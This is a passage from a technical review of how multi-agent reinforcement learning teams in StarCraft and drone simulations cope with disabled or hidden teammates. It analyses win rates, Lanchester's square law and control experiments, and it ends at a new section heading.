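Here $a_n$ is the agent's share of influence over the outcome, $c_n$ lists its capabilities, and $\bar c_{-n}$ is the weighted average of the others' capabilities. The double bars denote the largest difference in any one capability, and $C$ collects the remaining terms. The loss matters most when the agent is influential and unlike its teammates, as a lone healer is. But the proof assumes that rewards and events depend linearly on capabilities, and that the survivors' shares of influence grow to replace the lost agent's share. For eight identical marines the right-hand side is zero, which would mean that seven can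 do as well as eight. The theorem accounts for losing a special skill but not for having fewer units, and both matter in StarCraft.

In their StarCraft experiments, Mahajan and colleagues trained teams of ten on some line-ups and tested them on others. The enemy always had the same line-up, so a good team could win nearly every battle. In the hardest version for Terran units, the training teams combined two unit types and most test teams combined three. Other tests lowered the units' health or accuracy by a total equal to the loss of one teammate. For example, three marines might have 75%, 75% and 50% of their normal accuracy.

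QMIX and three other standard methods did poorly when line-ups changed, even with line-ups they had trained on. Giving the agents their teammates' unit types helped little, but information about reduced health or accuracy helped more. MAPPO's lower win rates on SMACv2, which uses random line-ups, also suggest that variety makes the task much harder.

### Drones that train in teams of different sizes

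Agents can learn to cope with losing a teammate without losing one in training. The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, in which Lamenza, de Souza and Endler simulate drones collecting data from up to 36 ground sensors. A drone collects a sensor's data by flying within 20 metres of it, and a mission succeeds if the team reaches every sensor within 500 seconds.

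Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of different sizes and another on teams of exactly five, with no drone failures during training. They then tested both policies on teams that started with five drones, each with a fixed probability of failing permanently at every step. As they raised this probability from 0 to 1, the fixed-team policy's success rate fell sharply, while the varied-team policy's stayed high.

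The simulator never disables the last working drone, so at a failure probability of 1, four of the five drones fail after the first step and the remaining one has to finish the mission alone. The varied-team policy should be well prepared for this, because about 37% of training missions in the main experiments have a single drone. Teams in those experiments range from one to eight drones, and the chance of drawing a team of $N$ is proportional to $1/N$. Lamenza and colleagues chose this rule because larger teams produce more training data per step. Giving every size the same probability lowered the success rate of lone drones by 9.7 points.

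Training with varied team sizes helps a team cope with drone failures because each failure leaves it in a familiar situation. When one of five drones fails, it disappears from its teammates' observations, and the rest of the mission is the same as one that starts with four drones in their current positions and only the remaining sensors to visit. Starting positions and sensor numbers are random in training, so the policy has trained on many similar missions. A policy trained only with five drones has not, and it may have learned to leave part of the area to teammates. In earlier work, Lamenza and colleagues found that policies trained on large teams did badly with fewer drones, while policies trained on small teams still worked with more, though less efficiently.

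Adding failures to the training did not consistently help. Policies trained with failure probabilities of 0, 0.05% and 0.2% per step all succeeded in 98.9% to 99.7% of missions, whichever of these rates was used in the test. But these rates are low for missions that take about half a minute. If a step lasts one second, a drone has only about a 6% chance of failing during a 31-second mission at the highest rate, so the comparison with the fixed-team policy is the more demanding test.

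Each result comes from a single training run, so the fixed-team policy may have been unusually poor. Another set of results, one policy's average mission time by team size, shows why testing many sizes is worthwhile. Failed missions are counted as 500 seconds.

| Drones at the start | Seeing up to seven teammates | Seeing only the nearest teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.8 s | 118.8 s |
| 2 | 148.9 s | 147.6 s |
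| 3 | 84.5 s | 47.0 s |
| 4 | 37.9 s | 36.3 s |
| 5 | 46.0 s | 30.4 s |
| 8 | 24.6 s | 21.4 s |

Two drones take longer to finish than one, and five take longer than four. If a tester only removed one drone from a team of five, the loss would seem to help, and the tester would not learn that pairs are slower than single drones. Trios finish much sooner when each drone sees only its nearest teammate, so information about the other teammate appears to make their choices worse.

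The average time over team sizes from one to eight is 64 seconds, about twice the time in the failure tests for a policy with apparently the same training. The tests may have used different numbers of sensors. If they didn't, luck in training affects the time more than any of the failure rates that Lamenza and colleagues compared.

### Why the design of the network matters

Most of the StarCraft policies discussed so far need an observation of fixed length. On 8m each marine observes 80 numbers, but in a team of seven facing the same eight enemies it would observe only 75. A tester can pad the observation with five zeros, as the game does when a teammate dies.

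Padding doesn't help when a team is too large for its network. On 3s5z, an observation has 128 numbers and each agent has 14 actions, compared with 80 and 11 on 2s3z. A network built for 2s3z has no inputs for the extra units and no outputs for attacking the extra enemies.

Leaving a disabled unit on the map avoids the problem, because neither the network nor the line-up has to change. This is probably one reason so many robustness tests use an idle or randomly acting unit instead of a smaller team.

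A more flexible network treats the units as a set. It processes each one separately and combines the results into a fixed-length summary, so the number of units can vary. The network must also handle a varying number of actions, because each enemy on the map adds an attack action. The transformer in Liu and colleagues' *MaskMA* scores an attack from the features of both the attacker and the target, so the same calculation works for any number of enemies.

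Flexible networks aren't always necessary. Lamenza and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on varying team sizes, padding the entries for absent drones with −1. Without failures, both networks ended with success rates near 100%, but the flexible one took 5.3 million training steps to first reach a steady 90%, while the padded one took 9.8 million. They did not report how the padded network performed with failures.

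### Results on unfamiliar StarCraft battles

Liu and colleagues trained their model to imitate expert play on 11 maps, then tested it on 60 others with different numbers and types of units. They compared it with MADT, an earlier transformer that also learns from recorded games. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tried a harder kind of transfer by training on 2s3z alone and testing on 3s5z. In their method, Diamond Attention, every agent draws a random number at each step and shares it with the team. Each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers, so identical agents can take different roles.

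Kim and colleagues tested LEICA, which gives agents extra reward for actions likely to influence how the enemy responds. They varied the enemy's strategy and starting distance but kept the team's line-up the same.

| Method | What is new in the test | Win rate in familiar battles | Win rate in new battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskMA | Line-ups and numbers | 89.4% | 77.8% |
| MADT | Line-ups and numbers | 51.8% | 43.7% |
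| Diamond Attention | Larger armies | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Diamond Attention without random ranks | Larger armies | 100% | 0% |
| LEICA | Enemy strategy and distance | 78.2% | 59.5% |
| MAPPO | Enemy strategy and distance | 61.0% | 34.5% |

MaskMA provides the best evidence that one policy can handle many teams. Its win rate was similar on small maps (74% with up to ten units) and large ones (79% with more than 20). But it learned from experts that had already mastered each training map, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce the same flexibility.

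Diamond Attention without random ranks could run on 3s5z but lost every battle, so a network that accepts more units doesn't necessarily use them well. Patil and colleagues conclude that the random ranks make the transfer possible. The ranks also have a drawback, since the full method won fewer battles on its training map than QMIX and MAPPO, which both won every battle there. Sharing random numbers during battle also breaks SMAC's rule that agents may use only their own observations. The transfer test used larger armies on both sides, so it is only indirect evidence about losing a teammate. In a simpler task without enemies, a policy trained with four agents also worked well with two or three.

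More variety in training doesn't guarantee better results. MaskMA won more battles on new maps as the number of training maps grew, especially from five to eight. But LEICA's win rate against new strategies fell from 89.4% after training on three combinations of strategy and distance to 55.1% after ten and 33.9% after 30. The test battles also changed, so these three figures aren't directly comparable, but the win rate in familiar battles fell too, from 94.9% to 63.5%. LEICA trained for 10 million steps in every case, so it had fewer steps for each combination as the number of combinations grew.

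An average over many maps can also hide poor results with the line-up left after a unit fails. MaskMA averaged 77.8% on new maps and won 86.7% of battles on 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines fight nine. With only seven marines against the nine, it lost every battle, much as it lost nearly all battles in which one of the eight stopped early on. When an eighth marine joined the seven a fifth of the way through, the team won 80.5%, so the policy could use a new teammate well.

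### What the remaining agents can't know

Training on many teams may not help if the surviving agents can't find out what has changed. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Position* for systems such as warehouse robots, which must keep working together as goals and roles change. Agents that act only on local observations may lack the information they need to reorganise. The paper proposes a coordinator that sees the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a high-level instruction, such as a new role.

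They illustrate the problem with a game in which $N$ identical agents simultaneously choose among $N$ lanes. The team earns 1 for each agent that is alone in its lane and loses $c$ for each agent that shares one. The best result is $N$, with one agent in every lane. But the agents have no way to tell themselves apart, so they all follow the same rule. The only such rule from which no agent gains by deviating is to choose every lane with equal probability. An agent is then alone only if the other $N-1$ agents all pick different lanes from its own, so

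$$\Pr(\text{collision})=1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1}.$$

The probability that a given agent collides is 50% for a team of two and 58% for a team of four, and it approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as the team grows. If $c$ is above about 0.58, a large team loses more than it earns. A coordinator that assigns each agent a different lane prevents every collision.

The proof shows that training can't prevent collisions among identical agents that choose once, simultaneously and without a shared signal. It doesn't show that decentralised teams fail in general. Lee, Sathish and colleagues don't claim this, and they accept that agents with identity numbers or fixed roles can learn who takes which lane. Agents that play repeatedly and notice collisions could also avoid further ones by staying in a lane when alone and choosing again otherwise. Even sharing random numbers is enough, because the agents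 can take lanes in order of the numbers they drew. Patil and colleagues' method solved a similar game every time with two or three agents, but training failed with five.

In a second version of the game, fixed roles are not enough. Four agents play for 200 steps under a rule that determines which lane each should use. The rule changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator sees it. If the coordinator sends instructions at least that often, the team can follow every change. Without instructions, the agents continue with outdated roles. This result depends on the agents being unable to tell when they are in the wrong lane, since an agent that could tell would need at most three more tries to find the right one. The coordinator is also a new point of failure. In one setting, losing it cut the total reward from 670 to 432.

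A disabled marine is easier to detect than the hidden rule because its teammates can see that it never moves. The drones have even better information, since they share their positions and a record of which sensors they have visited. The objection is about teams without such information, so the drones' success doesn't answer it.

In StarCraft, a low win rate after a failure may reflect missing information as well as poor training. A researcher could separate these causes by training two teams on the same range of line-ups and failures, and adding a marker for disabled teammates, like AACFT's, to only one team's observations. If the team with the marker wins many more battles after a failure, missing information explains part of the other team's losses.

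## Fewer units or poor coordination?

Ellis and colleagues note that SMAC maps with extra enemy units are often harder than maps with equal armies. A lower win rate with a unit disabled is therefore not enough to show brittle coordination. We also need to know how many of the lost battles a better policy could have won.

### Splitting the drop

Let $W^*$ be the attainable win rate, the highest that any policy could reach in the perturbed battle using only what each agent observes. The drop from the nominal win rate $W_0$ to the perturbed win rate $W_p$ then has two parts:

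$$W_0-W_p=\underbrace{(W_0-W^*)}_{\text{harder battle}}+\underbrace{(W^*-W_p)}_{\text{policy failure}}.$$

Nobody knows $W^*$ for a StarCraft battle, but any team's win rate in the perturbed battle is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. If the highest known win rate is $L$, policy failure accounts for at least $L-W_p$ of the drop and the harder battle for at most $W_0-L$.

On 8m, QMIX's win rate falls by 79.5 percentage points when one marine is disabled. IBAL wins 87.0% of battles in the same test, so at least 73.7 of those points were recoverable, and the harder battle explains at most 5.8. Even if IBAL's true win rate were 74%, the lower end of the widest interval calculated earlier, about 61 points would be recoverable. IBAL also wins 99.3% of battles when all eight marines work, so a team can do well with a disabled marine without doing worse in normal battles.

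By the same calculation, more than 80% of QMIX's loss with one unit disabled was recoverable on every map except 3m. With two units disabled on 1c3s5z and MMM, the proportion known to be recoverable fell below 60%.

The harder-battle part can even be negative. On 1c3s5z, IBAL wins 99.0% of battles with a unit disabled, slightly more than QMIX wins with all its units working. This happens because QMIX's nominal play falls a little short of the best possible, not because losing a unit helps.

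When two methods face the same test, the attainable win rate is the same for both, so IBAL's lead over QMIX on 8m comes entirely from the difference between their policies. The difficulty of the battle matters when we compare a team's win rate in the test with its nominal win rate, or results on one map with results on another.

### Tests that no team wins

On 3m, QMIX's win rate falls from 96.0% to zero, while the best known win rate under the same conditions is IBAL's 25.0%. At least 25 of the 96 lost percentage points were therefore recoverable. The other 71 could be lost because the battle is harder, because nobody has yet found a better policy, or both.

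A low win rate, even from the best known method, is weak evidence that a battle is unwinnable. On 2s3z with one unit disabled, IBAL won 81.7% of battles, while the eight methods compared with it each won at most 8.3%. Without IBAL's result, a researcher could easily have concluded that four working units can't beat five.

The same caution applies to Dis-2 on 3m, 3s_vs_3z, 2s3z and 8m, which Lee and colleagues leave out as unsolved. The nine methods they tested failed on all four maps, but the maps may differ widely in how winnable they are. On 3m, a single working marine would have to beat three, which is probably close to impossible. On 8m, six marines would face eight, and it is less obvious whether they could win. Dis-2 on MMM also looks hopeless for QMIX, but IBAL wins more than half of those battles. It would be better to report the zeros and call the attainable win rate unknown.

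### A marine that fails partway through

In the malfunction test in *MaskMA*, Liu and colleagues made one of the eight marines stop partway through the battle on 8m_vs_9m, one of the policy's training maps. A useful comparison is their test on 7m_vs_9m, where they added an eighth marine partway through. The table matches the two tests by the share of the battle for which the eighth marine was available. Each win rate is an average over four seeds, with 32 battles per seed.

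| Share of the battle with the eighth marine | One of eight stops | An eighth joins seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| One fifth | 1.6% | 10.9% |
| Two fifths | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Three fifths | 71.1% | 78.1% |
| Four fifths | 86.7% | 80.5% |
| All | 86.7% | – |

The win rates in the two tests rise together, although the eighth marine is present at the start of the battle in one and at the end in the other. This pattern fits lost firepower better than confusion when a teammate suddenly stops. If confusion were the main problem, the added-marine test should have quite different results, because no marine is disabled in it. A marine that joins late also arrives unhurt, which may be why the added-marine test has the higher win rate in three of the four comparable rows.

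Another test by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave control of some of the eight marines to a weaker policy, which won 41.4% of battles when it controlled the whole team. When it controlled two marines, the team won 89.8%, about the same as MaskMA alone, so unfamiliar teammates did no visible harm as long as they kept fighting.

The comparison is limited, however, because MaskMA never trained on 7m_vs_9m. A team that had trained on it might win some battles, so MaskMA's 0% doesn't set an upper limit on the win rate. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the 0%, because MaskMA won 78.9% of battles on 10m_vs_11m, which was also new to it. The early collapse may therefore be due to lost strength, but the test can't rule out a poor policy.

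Liu and colleagues present the malfunction results as evidence of robustness, but only the results for later failures support this. Many battles are probably already decided by the time the latest failure occurs.

### What numbers alone predict

Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how much harder a battle becomes when one side loses a unit. Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916 as a model of combat with ranged weapons. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of units on each side, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast one unit of each side kills enemies, then

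$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\beta B,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-\alpha A .$$

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\alpha\,(A_0^2-A^2)=\beta\,(B_0^2-B^2),$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting numbers. In an even fight, where $\alpha=\beta$, the smaller side loses all its units and the larger side keeps a share of

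$$\frac{B}{B_0}=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{A_0}{B_0}\right)^2}.$$

The larger side kills enemies faster, so it takes less fire and its lead keeps growing. A small advantage in numbers therefore leaves it with many survivors.

By the same law, the smaller side can force a draw if each of its units is $(B_0/A_0)^2$ times as effective as an enemy unit. Seven marines would each have to be 31% more effective to draw against eight.

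Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, adapted the law to predict battle results in the original StarCraft. They found that an exponent of about 1.56 worked better on average than 2. Their battles mixed ranged and melee units, and melee combat weakens the advantage of numbers because some units must wait for an opponent. The square law may fit marines better, since they all shoot, but the table includes both exponents.

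| Marines | Enemies left, exponent 2 | Enemies left, exponent 1.56 | Extra effectiveness needed for a draw, exponent 2 | A learned team's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 v 11 | 42% | 28% | 21% | 97% (QMIX) |
| 8 v 9 | 46% | 32% | 27% | 86.7% (MaskMA) |
| 7 v 8 | 48% | 34% | 31% | 87.0% (IBAL, plus an idle marine) |
| 5 v 6 | 55% | 41% | 44% | 70% (QMIX) |
| 7 v 9 | 63% | 49% | 65% | 0% (MaskMA, new map) |
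| 2 v 3 | 75% | 62% | 125% | 25.0% (IBAL, plus an idle marine) |

Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX on those maps, and their results show that trained teams win most of their battles at both five against six and eight against nine. Seven against eight is a smaller handicap than the first and a slightly larger one than the second. This is evidence, independent of IBAL, that seven marines can usually beat eight if they have trained for it. QMIX's 13.3% is far below what such a team would be expected to win.

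The law suggests the opposite for 3m. To win, two marines would each have to be more than twice as effective as an enemy, a far greater handicap than on the maps where trained teams win, so most of the loss on 3m could be unavoidable. In MaskMA's test, an early failure raises the advantage each unit needs from 27% towards 65%, so lost strength is a plausible cause of the collapse there too.

The law assumes identical units that can always shoot, and it ignores range, terrain and movement. On 3s_vs_3z, disabling one unit also leaves two against three, yet IBAL wins 93.5% of those battles. Stalkers can shoot at Zealots while staying out of their reach, which marines can't do against other marines. The law also covers only the units that fight, so it doesn't account for a marine that stands still and gets shot.

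### What an idle marine is worth

We can extend the law to include an idle marine. Suppose $A$ working marines and one idle marine face $B_0$ enemies in an otherwise even fight, and the enemies shoot the idle marine first. All $A$ working marines keep shooting until it dies. The number of enemies left at the end is then

$$B=\sqrt{B_0^2-A^2-2A}=\sqrt{B_0^2-(A+1)^2+1}.$$

This leaves one enemy on both 8m and 3m, whereas removing the marine altogether leaves 3.9 on 8m and 2.2 on 3m. An idle marine that dies first is almost as useful as a working one, because the first marine to die gets little chance to shoot anyway. If the enemies shoot the idle marine last, it makes no difference to the fight.

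The difficulty of Dis-1 therefore depends heavily on where the enemies aim, which the team can partly influence. Enemies come to the allied units at the start of a battle, so a team that waits beside its idle marine may get the enemies to waste shots on the marine. A policy that did this would be exploiting the test's design, but the attainable win rate has to include wins gained this way.

### Reduced health as a comparison

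Reducing the marines' health shows how a team copes with a harder battle when all its units still work. Stanescu and colleagues start by assuming that an injured unit's strength is proportional to its remaining health. For marines, it is better to count the hits they can take: eight at full health, seven with 10% or 15% less, and six with 20% less. To draw against healthy enemies, each marine would have to be 14% more effective if it can take seven hits and 33% more effective if it can take six.

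The table compares these handicaps with Dis-1. For the idle marine, the lower figure applies if the enemies shoot it first, and the higher figure applies if they ignore it.

| Test | Extra effectiveness needed | QMIX | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, full health | 0% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 3m, 10% less health | 14% | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| 3m, 15% less health | 14% | 62.0% | 83.8% |
| 3m, 20% less health | 33% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
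| 3m, one marine idle | 13% to 125% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 8m, full health | 0% | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| 8m, 10% less health | 14% | 54.3% | 92.3% |
| 8m, 15% less health | 14% | 52.5% | 89.8% |
| 8m, 20% less health | 33% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 8m, one marine idle | 2% to 31% | 13.3% | 87.0% |

The win rates on 3m fall in the same steps as those on 8m. The hit-count explanation is inferred from the game's numbers, not given by Lee and colleagues, but their other results support it. Across all nine methods on the two marine maps, 14 of 18 win rates are higher with 15% less health than with 10% less, so the extra cut seems to do no harm there. On the other four maps, 33 of 36 win rates are lower with the extra cut.

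Hit counts may not explain every sudden fall, though. On 3s_vs_3z, which has no marines, QMIX's win rate drops from 76.7% to 2.1% between the 15% and 20% cuts.

The health tests also show that policy failure includes more than brittle coordination. With 10% less health on 8m, QMIX loses 38.5 points although all eight marines are working normally. IBAL wins 92.3% of battles in the same test, so 38.0 of those points were recoverable. QMIX's team seems to win many of its normal battles narrowly, so a small handicap turns them into defeats. These narrow wins may also explain some of the 73.7 recoverable points that it loses with a marine disabled.

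IBAL also does better than QMIX at every health level on the other four maps, and its lead is usually largest when health is cut the most.

| Map | QMIX with 10%, 15% and 20% less health | IBAL with 10%, 15% and 20% less health |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 89.0%, 76.7%, 2.1% | 99.7%, 99.9%, 81.7% |
| 2s3z | 80.7%, 46.2%, 33.0% | 92.7%, 78.0%, 59.3% |
| 1c3s5z | 85.3%, 84.3%, 66.3% | 93.3%, 86.7%, 83.3% |
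| MMM | 87.7%, 74.0%, 39.6% | 94.3%, 89.7%, 86.7% |

IBAL's training doesn't include reduced health, so these results suggest that its teams fight better in general. That makes it harder to attribute IBAL's lead in Dis-1 to a special ability to reorganise when a teammate is missing.

### Did the idle marine draw fire?

Lee and colleagues' results on 3m suggest that enemies do shoot the disabled unit. Two healthy marines are weaker than three with 20% less health each, because they have two thirds of the firepower and can absorb 16 hits in total instead of 18. Yet IBAL won 25.0% of battles with two healthy marines and an idle one, while none of the nine methods won more than 6% with the three weakened marines. This would be very surprising if the idle marine contributed nothing.

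The results on 8m fit the same explanation. Seven healthy marines should be about as strong as eight with 20% less health, since the seven need an advantage of 31% and the eight need 33%. Yet IBAL wins 87.0% of battles with an idle marine and only 20.0% with the health cut. IBAL's practice with teammates that contribute little could account for much of this gap. But QMIX had no such practice, and it also does better with the idle marine, winning 13.3% of battles compared with none with the health cut.

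*MaskMA* provides some evidence against this. If the nine enemies had shot the idle marine first, about 4.2 of them would have survived under the square law, almost the same as the 4.1 left after a normal fight between eight and nine. The failure should then have made little difference, but Liu and colleagues found that an early failure led to defeat in nearly every battle. Perhaps the other marines left the idle one behind, or the policy coped badly with the failure.

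If idle marines do draw fire in Dis-1, the attainable win rate is higher than in a true battle of seven against eight, and policy failure explains more of QMIX's loss. The attainable win rate on 3m could also be well above 25%. If enemies always shot the idle marine first, the handicap there would be similar to a 10% health cut, under which IBAL wins 76.0% of battles. But IBAL's 87.0% win rate on 8m would then overstate how well its team would do if a marine disappeared completely.

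### Controls that would separate the two parts

The most informative control is to train new teams with the same kind of disabling used in the test. For Dis-1 on 8m, a researcher would train QMIX with one randomly chosen marine idle in every battle. If this team won 90% of its battles, nearly all of ordinary QMIX's drop in win rate would be due to a failure of its policy. If it won only 15%, the harder battle would be a much more likely explanation, but the researcher should try other training methods before accepting it, because a failed training run doesn't prove that no policy can win.

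A team that always trains with an idle marine never has to detect whether one has failed. Training another team on a mixture of normal and perturbed battles would show how much this uncertainty lowers its win rate. For *MaskMA*, the equivalent control is a team trained on 7m_vs_9m.

The training would take a moderate amount of time. Lee and colleagues report that 10 million steps of QMIX training took about 53 hours on 8m and 58 hours on MMM with a single graphics card. Five training runs on 8m would therefore take 11 days on one such machine. On MMM, training separate teams for the loss of a Medivac, a Marauder and a Marine, with five runs each, would take about 36 days, though several machines could share the work.

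A tester can run the same trained policy twice, once with an idle marine and once with that marine removed from the start. A lower win rate after removal would suggest that the idle marine had been drawing fire. If the win rate rises instead, that would suggest a coordination failure, in which teammates relied on a marine that looked healthy but did nothing. The two effects can cancel out, so the tester should also record how much damage the idle marine takes and when it dies. These runs need no extra training and would show directly whether the marine draws enemy fire.

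A hand-written rule is a useful baseline because it has no learned expectations about its teammates, so its losses in the perturbed battle come mainly from reduced strength. Samvelyan and colleagues' rule of attacking the nearest enemy would work on 2s3z and 1c3s5z, where it normally wins most battles. If it still won half its battles on 2s3z with one unit idle, while QMIX won none, QMIX's losses would be hard to attribute to reduced strength.

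The same rule is much less useful when the team is already outnumbered. It won 12% of battles on 10m_vs_11m and none on 5m_vs_6m or 27m_vs_30m, where QMIX won 97%, 70% and 49%. Losing with this rule therefore doesn't show that a battle is unwinnable. The rule also ignores the limits on what each unit can see, so its win rate isn't a lower bound on the attainable win rate unless a researcher rewrites the rule to respect those limits.

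## Does hiding teammates test coordination or unfamiliar input?

A hidden marine keeps shooting and drawing fire, so its team is as strong as before. If the win rate falls, the cause is the change in what the other agents observe. The fall is evidence about teamwork only if it happened because those agents needed to know where their teammate was, for example to choose a target or hold their place in a line. It could also happen because their networks received a combination of numbers that never came up in training and reacted badly, as they might to any strange input.

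The split used for disabled units helps here too. Let $W_h$ be the win rate with teammates hidden and $W_h^*$ the highest win rate that any policy could reach with the same teammates hidden. Then

$$W_0-W_h=\underbrace{(W_0-W_h^*)}_{\text{value of the lost sight}}+\underbrace{(W_h^*-W_h)}_{\text{policy failure}}.$$

Policy failure now covers both relying on seeing a teammate when the team could have managed without doing so and reacting badly to unfamiliar input. Retraining a team with hidden teammates gives an estimate of $W_h^*$, but telling the two kinds of failure apart requires other evidence.

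### Training with partial views

MaskMA's results come closest to separating the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliar input. The version trained with every unit visible lost 49.7 percentage points of win rate when limited to the local view, but the version trained with random masking won 89.4% of battles under the same limit. Missing information therefore accounts for at most 1.9 of the 49.7 points, and changing only the training recovered the other 47.8.

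Liu and colleagues also tried fixed amounts of masking, and a version that trained only on local views.

| Share of units hidden in training | Win rate with full sight | Win rate with local view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 88.2% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Random, from none to all | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Everything outside the local view | 56.0% | 83.6% |

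The last row is the best evidence that unfamiliar input alone can greatly lower the win rate. The model trained on local views won 83.6% of battles with them but only 56.0% when it could see the whole map. Full sight includes everything in the local view, so the win rate fell by 28 points even though the agents lost no information. Much of the 50-point fall in the first row may have the same cause. Part of it may also come from real dependence, because a model that always saw the whole map could have learned to rely on distant units.

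The pattern doesn't depend on MaskMA's way of scoring attacks. Without that scoring, the model won far fewer battles, but masking in training had much the same effect. The version trained without masking won 44.7% of battles with full sight and 8.0% with the local view, while the version trained with masking won 39.5% and 39.9%.

These results are about training data more than teamwork. They don't show that agents can do without their teammates' positions, because the local view still includes nearby teammates.

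### What IBAL's attack hides

IBAL's attack hides teammates more selectively, using mutual information to decide which entries to remove. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, given that we already know $Z$, is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

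It is zero if $Y$ adds nothing to what $Z$ already tells us about $X$. For entry $d$ in agent $i$'s observation, Lee and colleagues add up the mutual information between that entry and the action that each teammate $j$ in the other group $G_2$ has just taken:

$$\text{score}_i(d)=\sum_{j\in G_2} I\!\left(o^i_{d,t+1};\,a^j_t \,\middle|\, a^i_t,\boldsymbol\tau_t\right).$$

The symbol $\boldsymbol\tau_t$ stands for the agents' histories. The attack sets the highest-scoring entries to zero. An entry that is always zero carries no information, so its mutual information also drops to zero.

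Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, so Lee and colleagues train a network to predict an agent's next observation from the history, the agent's own action and a teammate's action. They replace the teammate's real action with one from another moment. If the prediction of an entry gets much worse, that entry reveals a lot about what the teammate did. A teammate's coordinates, for example, should score highly because they change when the teammate walks north.

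But these observations would score highly even for an agent that ignores its teammates completely, because the score measures only what an observation reveals about them. The attack is a good way to remove information about teammates, but it doesn't show whether the agents needed it.

We also can't tell from QMIX's win rates under the attack whether hiding teammates tests coordination or unfamiliar input, because the attack forces actions as well. The table lists these win rates beside the Dis-1 results.

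| Map | QMIX under IBAL's attack | QMIX with one unit disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| 2s3z | 3.1% | 0% |
| 8m | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| 1c3s5z | 18.8% | 80.8% |
| MMM | 0% | 51.0% |

On the first three maps, the attack can control one unit at every step, and QMIX does about as badly when a unit stands still in full view, so hiding teammates may not have done any harm there. On 1c3s5z and MMM, the attack is far more damaging than a disabled unit, but it can also control up to four units at once and tends to make them retreat. Running the attack with its masks but without its forced actions would show how much hiding contributes, and would need no new training.

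### A table with the wrong label?

Lee and colleagues trained IBAL in its usual form, which zeroes the chosen entries, and in two variants that add Gaussian noise or an FGSM perturbation to the same entries. This comparison may not isolate the effect of zeros.

| Change to the chosen entries in training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 88.4 ± 3.30% | 88.7 ± 7.23% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1 ± 13.3% | 71.9 ± 22.1% |
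| FGSM | 38.5 ± 7.40% | 77.6 ± 3.60% |

Lee and colleagues label these as Dis-1 results, but their main Dis-1 results for IBAL are 87.0% on 8m and 92.7% on MMM. The figures in this comparison match IBAL's win rates under its own attack, which are 88.4 ± 3.32% and 88.7 ± 7.23%, so the label is probably wrong. If it is, the 88.7% on MMM is not evidence about the loss of a Medivac, and the lower bound of 27% calculated from the 92.7% still holds.

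The label also changes what the comparison means. Dis-1 doesn't alter observations, so a lead there for the team trained with zeros would suggest that practice without visible teammates helps more generally. Under IBAL's own attack, that team is the only one of the three that trained on the zeros used in the test, so we would expect it to lead even if the test measured only familiarity. Its lead over the team trained with Gaussian noise is also within the error on both maps, even with five runs per method.

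Another result gives some support to the teamwork explanation. On 8m with one marine disabled, training with random entries zeroed helped, but less than training with the highest-scoring entries zeroed. If only getting used to zeros mattered, the choice of entries should have made little difference. This result also depends on the Dis-1 label being correct.

### Removing information without surprising the network

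Ellis and colleagues measured the value of information without showing a network anything unfamiliar. On each map they trained three QMIX teams, which they called experts, and recorded over 12,000 battles by each. They then replaced certain features in the recordings with zeros and trained a new network to predict the scores the expert had given its actions when it could see everything. The new network saw these zeros from the start of training, so they were normal input.

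If the missing features matter, the new network should predict the expert's scores less accurately than one trained on the full recordings. The table gives the extra error as a percentage of the expert's average score. The maps include MMM2 (a harder version of MMM) and two sets of battles from SMACv2.

| Map | Without teammates' positions | Without anything about teammates | Without anything about enemies |
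|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| MMM2 | −0.2% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| SMACv2, 5 Terran units | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| SMACv2, 5 Zerg units | 0.6% | 4.4% | 7.4% |

Removing teammates' positions made almost no difference, adding at most 0.4% error on any of the nine SMAC maps tested. Removing all information about teammates mattered more, and on 3s5z_vs_3s6z it added about as much error as removing all information about enemies.

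Positions may matter more than these results suggest, because the network could partly infer them from other features, such as each teammate's last action. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, removing everything about teammates except their last actions added only 0.8%, while removing the last actions as well added 3.5%. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested on 8m don't observe last actions, so they may depend more on positions.

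Errors in predicted scores don't necessarily lose battles, either. An agent takes its highest-scoring action, so a small error can change its choice only if two actions have similar scores. That choice could be trivial or could decide the battle. Ellis and colleagues didn't test the new networks in battles, which would have shown how much the errors matter.

Still, the results make it plausible that a team trained without its teammates' positions could play nearly as well on these maps. If so, a large drop in win rate when a tester zeroes those positions would come mostly from the policy's failure to handle unfamiliar input, as it did for MaskMA.

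### A partner that walks out of view

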